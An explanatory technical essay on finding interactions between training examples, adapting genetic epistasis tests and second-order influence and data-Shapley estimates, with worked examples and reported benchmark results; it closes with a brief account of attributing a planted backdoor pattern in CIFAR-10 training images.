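The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs. If an analyst tests every pair for an interaction at the usual 5% level, more than 60 million pairs will appear to interact even if none do. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each pair then needs a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong) below 4 in 100 billion. Geneticists face even more pairs, which Beam, Motsinger-Reif and Doyle (2014) put at half a trillion for a modern genome-wide study in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease*.

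The geneticists' tests carry over to training data if each training run counts as an individual. No published study appears to use them this way. *ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for interactions among CIFAR-10 training images, but with a different method, and *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) uses the geneticists' interaction formula on the components of a trained network. Applying the tests to training data is therefore a proposal, supported by shared mathematics but not yet by experiments.

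### Testing every pair

The exhaustive method fits a small regression to each pair. Crawford, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies*, did this with PLINK, a standard genetics program, using the model

y = μ + βᵢxᵢ + βⱼxⱼ + αᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + error,

and testing whether αᵢⱼ is zero. For training data, y is the outcome of one run, and xᵢ is +1 if unit i was in that run's training set and −1 if it wasn't. If each run includes every unit with probability ½, αᵢⱼ is the pair's Fourier coefficient, and the average of y × xᵢ × xⱼ over the runs estimates it. One large matrix multiplication gives the estimates for all 1.25 billion pairs. With 300,000 runs this takes about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, which a modern GPU can do in minutes. Almost all the cost is in the training runs.

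The number of runs depends on R², the share of the outcome's variance that the pair's interaction explains. To have an 80% chance of detecting a weak interaction, an experimenter needs about

(z + 0.84)² / R²

runs, where z is the number of standard errors that the threshold requires. For a single pair chosen in advance, z is 1.96, and an interaction that explains 1% of the variance takes about 800 runs. For all pairs of 50,000 units, z is 6.6 and the same interaction takes about 5,500 runs. Searching a billion pairs thus costs only seven times as many runs as testing one, because z grows very slowly with the number of tests. The 300,000 runs of Ilyas and colleagues would be enough to detect a pair that explains 0.02% of the variance in one test image's margin. The variance includes seed noise, however, so a noisy outcome makes every pair's share smaller.

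An experimenter who can do some follow-up runs doesn't need such a strict threshold. With a p-value threshold of one in a million, about 1,250 pairs would pass by chance, but the screen would take 40% fewer runs, and new runs could then test the pairs that passed.

These figures are for finding a few strong interactions, and learning many weak ones takes far more data. Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025) simulated independent variants, each present in about half the population, which matches the design of random halves. A neural network began to capture the interactions only when the number of individuals reached about 20% of the number of possible pairs of variants. For 50,000 interacting units, that would be about 250 million training runs.

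### Preselecting units by their single effects

A common shortcut is to rank the variants by their single effects and test only the pairs among the top few. Keeping 100 leaves 4,950 pairs, and detecting an interaction that explains 1% of the variance then takes about 2,800 runs. This only cuts the number of runs by about half, but it can reduce computation enough to make it feasible to fit all the remaining interactions together. *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models* (2025) found that fitting a joint model of all pairs of 1,164 variants was infeasible. A model restricted to variants already identified as causal was feasible, and it predicted about as well as the neural networks under study.

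The shortcut fails if the interacting units have little effect separately. *Structure is not mechanism* reports an example in DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA. Disabling two particular rows of weights together raised the loss by 2.04, while the effects of disabling each one alone added up to only 0.03. A screen on single effects would probably have discarded both rows. Crawford and colleagues warn of the same problem with genetic variants, and note that this kind of filter can have much less power than an exhaustive search.

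With training data, the inclusion rate partly determines which pairs pass the filter. At 50% inclusion, the redundant pair and the complementary pair both have single-unit coefficients as large as their interaction coefficient, so a filter sensitive enough to detect the interaction should keep them. At 99% inclusion, each redundant copy has an average effect of only 0.01, so the filter will probably drop it. Filtering by influence functions will likewise tend to discard the duplicates that a search for interactions should find, but keep complementary pairs.

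Some pairs have no single effects even at 50% inclusion. If a document raises the outcome by 1 when a second document is present and lowers it by 1 when the second is absent, its average effect is zero, and only a test of the pair will find the interaction.

### Multifactor dimensionality reduction

Multifactor dimensionality reduction can find such pairs because it assumes nothing about the form of the interaction. For two training units, it sorts the runs into four cells according to whether both units, only the first, only the second or neither was present. It labels a cell "high" if the model answered the test question correctly more often in that cell than overall, and "low" otherwise. This combines the two units into one variable with two values, and the method checks how well that variable predicts the results of held-out runs. It repeats this for every pair, or for every triple using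 eight cells, and selects the combination that predicts best.

To judge whether the best score could be due to chance, an analyst shuffles the outcomes among the runs and repeats the calculation. This requires no further training but can take a lot of computation. Beam and colleagues calculate that 1,000 variants need 20,000 shuffles if each variant must pass a Bonferroni threshold. By the same rule, 1.25 billion pairs would need 25 billion shuffles. Comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffled search takes much less computation, perhaps 1,000 searches.

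Multifactor dimensionality reduction needs a yes-or-no outcome, so it discards the information in a margin or a loss. It can also give a good score to a pair of units that have strong single effects but don't interact, so a good score has to be compared with that of an additive model. The regression test is probably better for screening pairs, while multifactor dimensionality reduction makes most sense for triples among a few dozen units.

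### Testing one unit against all the others

MAPIT, the marginal epistasis test of Crawford and colleagues, asks whether a unit interacts with any of the others, without trying to identify its partners. For unit k, the model is

y = μ + βₖxₖ + Σ βₗxₗ + Σ αₗxₖxₗ + error,

where both sums run over all the other units l. With 50,000 units there are about 100,000 coefficients, often more than there are runs, so MAPIT doesn't estimate them separately. It treats them as random draws from normal distributions with mean zero. If there are n units, βₗ has variance ω²/(n − 1), αₗ has variance σ²/(n − 1), and the error has variance τ². The number that matters is σ², the variance component for all of unit k's pair interactions together. MAPIT tests whether it is zero.

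Comparing two runs shows where the evidence for σ² comes from. Let K be the similarity of their training sets, apart from unit k, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance. At 50% inclusion, and after removing unit k's own effect, the model predicts that the covariance of the two outcomes is

- (ω² + σ²)K if unit k is in both training sets or in neither
- (ω² − σ²)K if unit k is in only one of them.

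Runs with similar training data should have similar outcomes. If unit k changes the effects of the other units, that similarity will be weaker between runs that differ in unit k. MAPIT estimates ω², σ² and τ² by comparing the products of pairs of outcomes with these predictions.

This takes 50,000 tests instead of 1.25 billion, so the Bonferroni threshold rises to one in a million. But the estimate of σ² combines the noise from 49,999 products. If each unit is included independently with 50% probability, the estimate's standard error, as a share of the outcome's variance, is roughly √(2n) divided by the number of runs. The table shows about how many runs each test needs for an 80% chance of detecting interactions that explain 1% of the variance.

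| Test | 1,000 units | 50,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 800 | 800 |
| All pairs among 100 preselected units | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| All pairs | 3,800 | 5,500 |
| MAPIT, for all of one unit's interactions together | 22,000 | 180,000 |

The pairwise test is far better if the 1% comes from a single partner, but if it is spread evenly over many partners, each pair explains only a small part of it and the test needs proportionally more runs. MAPIT is better when a unit has more than about six partners among 1,000 units, or about 33 among 50,000. It is therefore a poor way to find duplicates, but it could help find something like a glossary that changes how the model learns from hundreds of other documents.

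Simulations by Crawford and colleagues showed the same pattern. They used the genomes of 2,938 people, with about 5,700 variants, and made ten "hub" variants interact with 10, 20, 50 or 100 others. The exhaustive test did better with 10 or 20 partners, and MAPIT did better with 50 or 100. Even at the lenient 5% significance level, however, MAPIT detected a variant whose interactions explained 1.2% of the trait's variance only about 30% of the time.

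MAPIT can also replace single effects as the filter in a two-stage search, and it found more of the true pairs in the simulations. The fruit fly study *Natural variation in the regulation of neurodevelopmental genes modifies flight performance* used MAPIT this way, then tested each variant that passed against all 1.9 million others. Testing only pairs of variants that had both passed would have missed a hub's partners if those partners had no other interactions.

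Later versions handle much larger datasets. FAME, introduced in *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* (Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues, 2025), speeds up the calculation by multiplying the large matrices by 100 random vectors. Fu and colleagues applied it to 53 traits in about 300,000 people and found 16 cases in which a variant's effect on a trait depended on the rest of the genome. In those cases, the interactions explained on average about 12 times as much variance as the variant's own effect. The interactions were hard to trace to particular partner variants. For a variant that affects a liver enzyme, two interactions that the researchers examined accounted for less than 1% of the signal. An experimenter might likewise learn that a document's effect depends on the rest of the corpus without learning which other documents matter.

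Sparse versions of the test restrict the sum to plausible partners. FAME can do this by chromosome, and a version for training data could use documents on the same topic. With 500 candidate partners instead of 49,999, the standard error and the number of runs needed both fall by a factor of ten. Testing several related outcomes together could also save runs, as *Leveraging the genetic correlation between traits improves the detection of epistasis* does with traits. This suits training data well because an experimenter can measure one trained model on any number of test examples.

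### Removing two or three units at a time

Searches for gene interactions in human populations have mostly failed to account for the heritable variation that additive effects leave unexplained, according to Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues (2024) in *Considerations in the search for epistasis*. In yeast, by contrast, researchers can delete genes in any combination. Costanzo and colleagues published a map of yeast interactions in 2016 that covers about 23 million pairs of genes, according to *mSphere of Influence*. *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7* reports that the map contains about 550,000 negative interactions, in which the double mutant grows worse than expected.

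The screens measure fitness by the size of the yeast colonies, relative to a strain without the deletions. The score for a pair is

f₁₂ − f₁f₂,

the observed fitness of the double mutant minus the product of the two single-mutant fitnesses. If the single mutants have fitnesses of 0.8 and 0.7, the expected value is 0.56. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.3 then scores −0.26, which passes the cutoff of −0.2 that *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping* uses for a strong negative interaction.

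This multiplicative rule would detect the interaction in only one of the two standard pairs of documents. Removing either redundant copy leaves the outcome at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0, so the score is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. Removing either or both of the complementary documents lowers the outcome to 0, so the score is 0 − 0 × 0 = 0 and the interaction goes undetected. A product is a sensible expectation for colony growth, but the additive formula in log-odds is usually a better starting point for a trained model.

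Kuzmin and colleagues extended the screens to triple mutants. According to *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, their two studies measured 195,666 and 256,861 triples and reported 3,196 and 2,466 negative three-way interactions. With s₁₂ for the score of a pair, the three-way score is

f₁₂₃ − f₁f₂f₃ − s₁₂f₃ − s₁₃f₂ − s₂₃f₁.

*Resolving discrepancies* argues that this formula mixes scales, predicting fitness by multiplication but measuring departures from the prediction by subtraction, and that this can change the sign of the result. Suppose that each single mutant has a fitness of 1, each double mutant 0.5 and the triple mutant 0.1. Each pair scores −0.5, so the three-way score is 0.1 − 1 + 1.5 = +0.6. On a consistently multiplicative scale, the expected fitness of the triple mutant is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so 0.1 is slightly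 worse than expected and the interaction is negative. The same thing can happen with three documents, so an analyst should use one scale throughout.

Triple mutants can also show what a redundant pair does. *SCS3 and YFT2 Link Transcription of Phospholipid Biosynthetic Genes to ER Stress* studied two yeast genes with a shared function. The researchers made strains lacking the first gene, the second gene or both, and combined each strain with more than 4,000 other deletions. Interactions that appear only in the strain lacking both genes can point to the function that either gene can normally perform alone. An experimenter could similarly remove two near-identical training documents, then remove other documents one at a time to find those that matter only when the pair is missing.

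A robot can grow thousands of yeast colonies with little effort, but every combination of documents needs its own training runs. For 100 units, the full set, all single removals and all double removals make 5,051 conditions, and each may need dozens of runs. Random subsets take fewer runs for a broad search, while deliberate removal is better for testing a short list of suspected pairs in an existing corpus. If the list is too long to test in full, the experimenter can use the results so far to choose the next pairs. Xu, Jain and Denton (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data*, found that choosing pairs this way recovered significantly more known biological interactions than choosing them at random.

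### Phantom epistasis

In 2014, geneticists reported 501 pairs of variants that seemed to interact in controlling gene activity in human blood. Thirty of these also appeared in two other groups of people, at a strict threshold. Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, then examined complete genome sequences from 450 people. They replicated many of the interactions, but in each case a single third variant explained the whole effect. The original study had measured only some variants, and its data did not include these third ones.

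Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant omitted from the regression can look like an interaction between two others. Geneticists call this phantom epistasis. Suppose a third variant is usually present when variants 1 and 2 are both present, and rarely otherwise. The product x₁x₂ is then a good proxy for the third variant. If that variant affects the trait but is omitted, the product term picks up its effect.

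De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, worked out when phantom epistasis can occur. The two tested variants and the omitted one must all be correlated, but not so strongly that the tested variants' single effects fully capture the omitted variant's effect. In simulations with 250,000 people and no true interactions, up to 28% of tests were positive at the 5% level. The worst cases included pairs with a squared correlation of only about 0.1, which some earlier studies had treated as safe. More data raised the false positive rate, because the spurious effect stays the same size while the noise around it shrinks.

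The 2014 group at first replied that this could not explain interactions between variants far apart in the genome, which are not inherited together. They later found that their test also gave too many false positives for such pairs when a variant with a large additive effect was poorly measured. Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues withdrew the study in *Retraction Note* (2021). All 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, though one disagreed with the retraction. FAME had a similar problem. Its p-values were too small for variants already known to affect a trait until Fu and colleagues removed the additive effects of neighbouring variants, which reduced the significant results from 21 to 16.

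Including each training unit by an independent coin toss removes this source of error. A unit left out of the regression is then correlated with the product of two others only by chance in a particular sample, so leaving it out adds noise but no bias. Choosing exactly half of 50,000 units instead creates a slight negative correlation, but it is far too small to matter.

Grouped sampling can produce false interactions. Suppose a sampler includes each document on one topic with probability 0.9 in a quarter of the runs and 0.1 in the rest. Documents 1, 2 and 3 are all on this topic, but only document 3 affects the outcome, raising it by 1. Document 3 is present in 87% of runs that contain both of the others, 30% of those that contain only one, and 10% of those that contain neither. An analyst who leaves document 3 out of the analysis will therefore find an interaction of 0.87 − 0.30 − 0.30 +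 0.10 = 0.37 between documents 1 and 2.

Near-duplicates can have the same effect if the training pipeline removes them after sampling. Suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 are near-duplicates, only document 3 contains the answer to the test question, and the pipeline keeps the lowest-numbered copy in each sample. The model then trains on document 3 only if the sampler selects it and neither of the others. At 50% inclusion, the average outcome is ½ when documents 1 and 2 are both unselected and 0 otherwise, which gives them an apparent interaction of +½. The filter causes this real effect on the outcome, but the model has learned nothing useful from either document. Removing duplicates before defining the units avoids this.

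In both examples, the interaction disappears when the regression includes whether document 3 was actually present. Geneticists often can't do the equivalent, because they don't know which variant is missing. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, instead reconstruct how people's DNA is related and look for places where a suitable hidden variant could have arisen. With training data, researchers can check directly if they have a complete log of what each model trained on. A safer way to confirm an interaction is to train models with both documents, each one alone, and neither, while keeping everything else the same. Repeating the experiment with the same sampler is not enough, because phantom interactions replicate too.

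### Choosing the inclusion rate

The inclusion rate p has a large effect on the number of runs that a screen needs. At 50% inclusion, both members of a pair are absent from a quarter of the runs. At 99%, both are absent from one run in 10,000, so an experiment with 10,000 runs would on average observe that condition once. If outcomes have standard deviation s and there are m runs, the standard error of a pair's interaction is

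s / (p(1 − p)√m).

| Inclusion rate | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with both units absent | 25% | 6.25% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Runs needed, relative to 50% inclusion | 1 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 640 |

An inclusion rate of 50% is best for detecting an isolated pair, but not for larger groups. If there are ten copies of a document, two of them interact only when the other eight are absent, which happens in one in 256 random halves of the data. For k interchangeable copies, the pair interactions are easiest to detect at an inclusion rate of 1/k, or 10% for ten copies. For k documents that work only together, the best rate is 1 − 1/k, or 90% for ten documents. Both results assume that the noise doesn't change with the inclusion rate. Because the best rates differ, a screen at a single rate will tend to miss large groups of at least one kind.

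To avoid training models on too little data, the experimenter can randomise only the suspected examples and keep the rest of the corpus fixed. If 1,000 of 50,000 examples are each included with 50% probability and the other 49,000 are always present, each model trains on about 99% of the data, yet both members of any suspected pair are absent from a quarter of the runs. The number of pairs also falls from 1.25 billion to about 500,000. However, if the fixed part contains another copy of a suspected example, the model can learn the same content from it in every run, and the screen will find neither an effect nor an interaction. The experimenter should therefore search the whole corpus for near-duplicates of the suspected examples and randomise those too.

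## Estimating pair interactions from one trained model

An analyst can estimate how pairs of examples interact without retraining, using the gradients and curvature of a single trained model. Influence functions use the same quantities but keep only the first-order term, which makes them additive. The second-order terms give an estimate of each pair's interaction. The estimates measure changes relative to the full training set, so they suit questions about removing data from an existing corpus or adding to it, and they become less reliable as the change gets larger.

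### Two sources of non-additivity

As before, let H be the Hessian of the average training loss over N examples, gᵢ the gradient of the loss on example i, and f the outcome. An influence function estimates that removing example i shifts the trained parameters by

sᵢ = (1/N) H⁻¹gᵢ.

The effect of removing two examples together can differ from the sum of their separate effects for two reasons. The joint shift in the parameters may differ from sᵢ + sⱼ, the sum of the shifts from removing each example alone, or the outcome may respond non-linearly to the shift.

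Basu and colleagues' method addresses the parameters. If example i is already gone, removing example j has a different effect, because the loss has lost the curvature that example i contributed and because example j has a new gradient at the shifted parameters. Let Cᵢ be the Hessian of the loss on example i alone. The lost curvature adds (1/N) H⁻¹Cᵢsⱼ to the shift, and the new gradient adds (1/N) H⁻¹Cⱼsᵢ. The estimated interaction is the effect of this extra shift on the outcome:

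parameter term = (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹(Cᵢsⱼ + Cⱼsᵢ).

This leaves out the change in H as the parameters move, which depends on the third derivatives of the loss. Basu and colleagues assume these derivatives are small, and for squared error in linear regression they are zero. The published formula also contains factors for group size, because it raises the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total weight constant.

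Heo and colleagues' method addresses the outcome. It keeps the first-order shift, δ = Σ sᵢ, but expands the outcome to second order:

f(θ₀ + δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ ∇f · δ + ½ δ · Fδ,

where F is the Hessian of the outcome. Substituting the sum for δ gives three parts:

Σ ∇f · sᵢ + ½ Σ sᵢ · Fsᵢ + Σ sᵢ · Fsⱼ.

The last sum runs over all pairs in the group, and its terms are the estimated interactions. The other two parts are additive. Adding examples reverses the shifts, which changes the sign of the first part but not of the other two. If the outcome is a loss, a positive pair term means the two examples are redundant, because the loss after adding both is higher than their separate effects predict.

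### What each term misses

The two outer points of the earlier ten-point regression show how the two terms differ. Removing both raises the prediction at the test point from 8 to 10, with an interaction of −1.2. If the correct answer there is 10, the squared error falls from 4 to 0. The table gives the estimated effect of removing both points, and their interaction, for each outcome.

| Estimate | Prediction: joint effect | Prediction: interaction | Squared error: joint effect | Squared error: interaction |
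|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1.60 | 0 | −6.40 | 0 |
| With Heo and colleagues' terms | 1.60 | 0 | −3.84 | 0.96 |
| With Basu and colleagues' terms | 1.92 | −0.48 | −7.68 | 1.92 |
| With both | 1.92 | −0.48 | −5.12 | 2.88 |
| Exact | 2.00 | −1.20 | −4.00 | 2.40 |

A linear regression's prediction is a linear function of its parameters, so F is zero, and Heo and colleagues' pair term is zero for every pair of examples. The exact interaction comes entirely from how the parameters respond. Basu and colleagues' term has the right sign but is only 40% of the exact size, because it stops after the first round of knock-on effects in Hu and colleagues' series.

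Log-odds in a logistic regression are also linear in the parameters, so the pair term vanishes there. An analyst who follows the usual advice to measure effects in log-odds would therefore find no interactions with this method. If the outcome is the loss on one test example, the pair term in a linear model is the product of the two examples' effects on the prediction, times a constant. This interaction comes from the outcome scale, so it is what geneticists call global epistasis.

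For squared error, the influence function predicts a fall of 6.4, which is impossible because the error starts at 4. Heo and colleagues' terms correct this to 3.84, very close to the truth, but underestimate the interaction by more than half. The joint estimate is good partly because errors in the single-effect and interaction estimates cancel. Including both corrections improves the interaction estimate but makes the joint estimate worse. Accurate estimates for groups are therefore weak evidence that the estimates for individual pairs are accurate.

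### Similar examples with equal and different labels

For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive a formula that shows what determines the sign of the pair term. The gradient for an example with features xᵢ, label yᵢ (0 or 1) and predicted probability pᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Substituting this into sᵢ · Fsⱼ gives

pair term = (1/N²)(pᵢ − yᵢ)(pⱼ − yⱼ) × (xᵢ · H⁻¹FH⁻¹xⱼ).

The last factor measures how similar the two examples' features are, with more weight on directions that matter to the outcome. The error pᵢ − yᵢ is positive for label 0 and negative for label 1, so the product of the two errors is positive if the labels match and negative if they differ. When the outcome is a loss, similar examples, for which the last factor is positive, are therefore redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different ones.

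Heo and colleagues connect this with two familiar ideas in machine learning. Similar examples from the same class repeat the same evidence, while similar examples from different classes help locate the boundary between them. But a pair can also count as complementary without being useful. When two examples have identical features, predicted probabilities of ½ and opposite labels, one of which may be wrong, their shifts are equal and opposite, so adding both leaves the parameters unchanged. Adding either one alone would move the parameters and incur a curvature penalty of ½ s · Fs. The pair counts as complementary because both penalties disappear when the examples are added together.

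The result extends to neural networks if the gradients of the network's raw scores replace the features. With more than two classes, the effect of different labels becomes weaker. Heo and colleagues work out an example in which every prediction puts most of its probability on the correct class and spreads the rest evenly. The errors of two examples then have a positive alignment if the examples share a class and a negative one if they don't. With C classes, the positive alignment is C − 1 times as large in magnitude, or nine times for ten classes. Measurements on three image classifiers agreed with the predicted signs. Averaged by class pair, the pair terms were highest within a class and lowest between classes of visually similar items.

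### Tests against retraining

Basu and colleagues tested their method on logistic regressions, using test examples that the model had misclassified. On handwritten digits, they compared the estimated effects of removing groups of up to 60% of the training data with the actual effects, measured by retraining. For random groups, the second-order term made little difference until the groups were large. When more than 36% of the data was removed, the term almost always raised the correlation between estimated and actual effects by over 40%. For groups of examples from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. On a small neural network, however, the estimates were too small and had no significant correlation with the actual effects, with or without the second-order term.

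Heo and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and model: a logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits; small networks on clothing images, concrete strength data and Parkinson's disease measurements; and a larger network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they removed up to 50 groups one at a time, retrained from scratch and recorded the change in average test loss. Their estimator had a higher rank correlation with the actual changes than the influence function did in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the influence function.

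The test used groups chosen to be difficult for additive methods. Each group contained a random training example and the examples on which the model's outputs were most similar to its output on that one, 400 examples in all (100 for the small concrete dataset). Earlier work had shown that additive estimates fail on groups like these, so the improvement may be much smaller for random groups. Measuring average test loss may also favour the method, because a trained model is usually close to a minimum of that loss, where the first-order term is small and curvature accounts for more of the change. This may not hold for the loss on a single test example.

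The test also provides little evidence about particular pairs. A group of 400 examples contains 79,800 pairs, and retraining measures only their combined effect. The pair terms could still be useful for screening. Once the shifts are available in compressed form, one matrix multiplication gives the pair terms for the whole dataset. An experimenter could then test the strongest by retraining.

### Why the parameter term was unstable

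In the linear regression example, only Basu and colleagues' term detected an interaction in the prediction. But when Heo and colleagues used both corrections on a neural network, the rank correlations either barely changed or dropped substantially. Adding only the parameter term to the influence function also gave unstable results.

Their explanation is that a network's trained parameters need not change smoothly when the weights of the examples change. The minimum of a convex loss moves gradually as an example's weight decreases, but a neural network's loss has many minima and flat regions, so a small change in weight can lead training to a different minimum. The second derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the weights may therefore be very large or may not exist. The test loss, by contrast, is usually a smooth function of the parameters, so its curvature is easier to estimate.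 The same objection applies to the first-order shift, which both methods use, but second derivatives are more sensitive to the problem.

The missing third derivatives could be another cause. Basu and colleagues' experiments suggest that these are small enough to ignore in logistic regression, but that may not be true of neural networks. The squared-error example also showed that the parameter term can make a joint estimate worse even in a linear model with a smooth path. For a neural network, using Heo and colleagues' terms alone is safer, although they miss interactions in the parameters.

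### Selecting instruction data

The same estimator can choose training data. Starting with an empty selection, Heo and colleagues' greedy method repeatedly adds the candidate with the lowest score,

−∇f · sᵢ + t · Fsᵢ + ½ sᵢ · Fsᵢ,

where t is the sum of the shifts of the examples selected so far. The first term favours candidates that should lower the loss. The second penalises candidates that overlap with the current selection. The third depends only on the candidate and penalises examples with large shifts. The method needs no retraining between choices, unlike adaptive greedy selection in regression, because it only has to update the running total.

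In small experiments on digits and clothing, the method chose subsets from pools of 5,000 images. Ranking by influence alone produced small subsets dominated by a few classes, and networks trained on them did worse than those trained on random subsets. With the interaction term, the subsets were as varied as random ones and gave a lower test loss.

Heo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions and answers. They selected a separate set for each of seven tasks. GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and ECQA test science and common sense, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. They compared the method with random selection, additive influence and three other baselines: LESS, which ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to those of the task, and RDS+ and NV-Embed, which compare representations of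 the text. The table shows average scores over five seeds.

| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | ECQA | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 90.0 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Additive influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 88.7 | 48.7 | 77.4 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 90.1 | 62.1 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 88.7 | 52.2 | 75.1 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
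| NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 89.0 | 53.9 | 75.1 | 71.8 | 76.5 | 61.8 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 90.4 | 63.4 | 79.4 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

Additive influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks. The interaction-aware method beat random selection on all seven and scored highest on five. Text-similarity methods scored highest on the other two, GSM8K and ECQA. On GSM8K, RDS+ scored 58.4 and NV-Embed 58.0, while the interaction-aware method scored 52.7. On ECQA, NV-Embed was slightly ahead. Heo and colleagues suggest that similarity search suits GSM8K because its problems are short, simple and much alike. For a narrow task like this, searching for similar text may work better than estimating influence.

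The improvement over additive influence is large and requires almost no extra compute. Both methods took about 31 GPU-hours, compared with 315 for LESS, and the greedy step added less than a minute per task. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from interactions between examples. Additive influence omits both the overlap penalty and the penalty on large individual shifts, and the second could help by itself if the highest-ranked examples are outliers. Testing a version with only the individual penalty would separate their effects.

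The estimator is also used in a different setting from the one it models. It predicts the effect of adding a few examples to a partly trained model's training data, but the final model starts from the original Llama checkpoint and trains only on the selected examples. The scores therefore show that the method selects data well, but they don't test its predictions of group effects.

### Interactions within a training step

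In-Run Data Shapley applies a similar second-order expansion to each step of a training run. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, ask how the test loss would have changed at that step if only some of the examples in the batch had contributed. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, example i shifts the parameters by −ηgᵢ, where η is the step size. Expanding the test loss to second order gives each pair in the batch an interaction of

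η² gᵢ · Fgⱼ.

This is Heo and colleagues' pair term with a different shift, and it doesn't require inverting a Hessian. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally between the two examples. Example i therefore receives

−η ∇f · gᵢ + ½ η² gᵢ · F Σ gⱼ

for the step, where the sum runs over the whole batch, including i. Its final score is the total over all steps. The first term alone is the idealised version of TracIn. If the batch contains several copies of a helpful example, the second term reduces the credit that each copy gets.

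As with any Shapley value, the scores alone don't reveal the interactions, so an analyst who wants them has to record the pair terms separately. Even then, the formula includes only pairs in the same batch. With batches of 500 from a dataset of 50,000, two given examples share a batch in about 1% of passes through the data. If one copy of a document comes a thousand steps after the other, the later copy will probably have a smaller gradient, and so get less credit, because the model has already learned the content. But its score doesn't show that the first copy reduced that credit.

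Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the Pile, a large collection of text. Their first-order approximation of the change in loss from a single step was generally within 10% of the true value, and their second-order one within 4%. The second-order version roughly doubled the training time, while the first-order version added very little. The two gave nearly the same results. When the test text shared a topic with a training document but was otherwise unrelated, that document ranked 146th on average out of about 320,000 by first-order score and 142nd by second-order score. Removing all documents with negative scores reduced the training needed to reach a given loss by about 25% with either version. Interactions within a batch were evidently too small to matter much for these tasks, but this comparison doesn't measure interactions over the whole run.

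The formula also assumes SGD, but most language models are trained with Adam, which scales the step for each parameter by the size of its recent gradients. The step is then not a sum of separate contributions from each example, so even the parameter update contains interactions. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.06 between Data Shapley values from retraining with SGD and those from retraining with Adam. But within a single Adam run, the SGD formula's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual one-step effects of the examples.

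Ding and colleagues derived a version for Adam that raised this correlation above 0.99 and kept 95% of normal training speed. It treats the optimiser's record of past gradients as fixed and uses a first-order expansion of the loss, so its scores are additive. It measures single contributions under Adam better, but it omits the pair term that made the second-order version relevant to interactions.

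### Scoring a set by the information it provides

Another approach is to score a set of examples as a whole. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure how much more uncertain a prediction would be without the set. They approximate the trained network by a Bayesian linear regression that uses the network's gradients as features. This gives every prediction a variance, and the information loss from withholding a set S is

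½ log(variance without S / variance with all the data).

Suppose the training data consist of two copies of one example, the test query has the same features, and the prior and noise variances are both 1. With n copies present, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + n). Removing one copy raises it from 1/3 to 1/2, an information loss of 0.20. Removing both raises it to 1, a loss of 0.55, which is more than twice the loss from removing one. The score therefore reflects the copies' redundancy without a separate interaction term.

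Optimising information loss takes a lot of computation because it depends on all the remaining data. Tailor and colleagues therefore also use information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from training on S alone, which is measured relative to the empty set instead of the full set. They prove that the two scores agree when the noise variance is large. In that case, their shared term is proportional to the sum of the squared similarities between the query and each member of S. This sum is additive, so the proof applies only where interactions have almost disappeared.

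Contrary to what Tailor and colleagues state, information gain about a single query does not always have diminishing returns. If it did, greedy selection would be guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible gain. Suppose the query depends on an unknown quantity a, one example measures a + b, and another measures b. If a and b are independent with variance 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the first example alone gives a gain of 0.32 and the second alone gives none, but together they give 0.92. The score can therefore represent complementary examples, but greedy selection may miss them.

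The variance depends on the examples' features, not their labels. Two similar examples are redundant by this measure even if their labels differ, whereas in Heo and colleagues' formula the labels determine the sign. The score also can't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, so it is better suited to finding the data behind a prediction than to predicting whether removing that data would improve the model.

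This was enough to identify planted training data in a test. Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images wrong labels, so that the network misclassified any image with the pattern. For each test image with the pattern, they looked for the 50 training images responsible. Information loss found nearly all of them and information gain found 97%, while an influence function found 6%. But simply comparing the network's internal representations found 98.5%, so the task didn't require a model of interactions.

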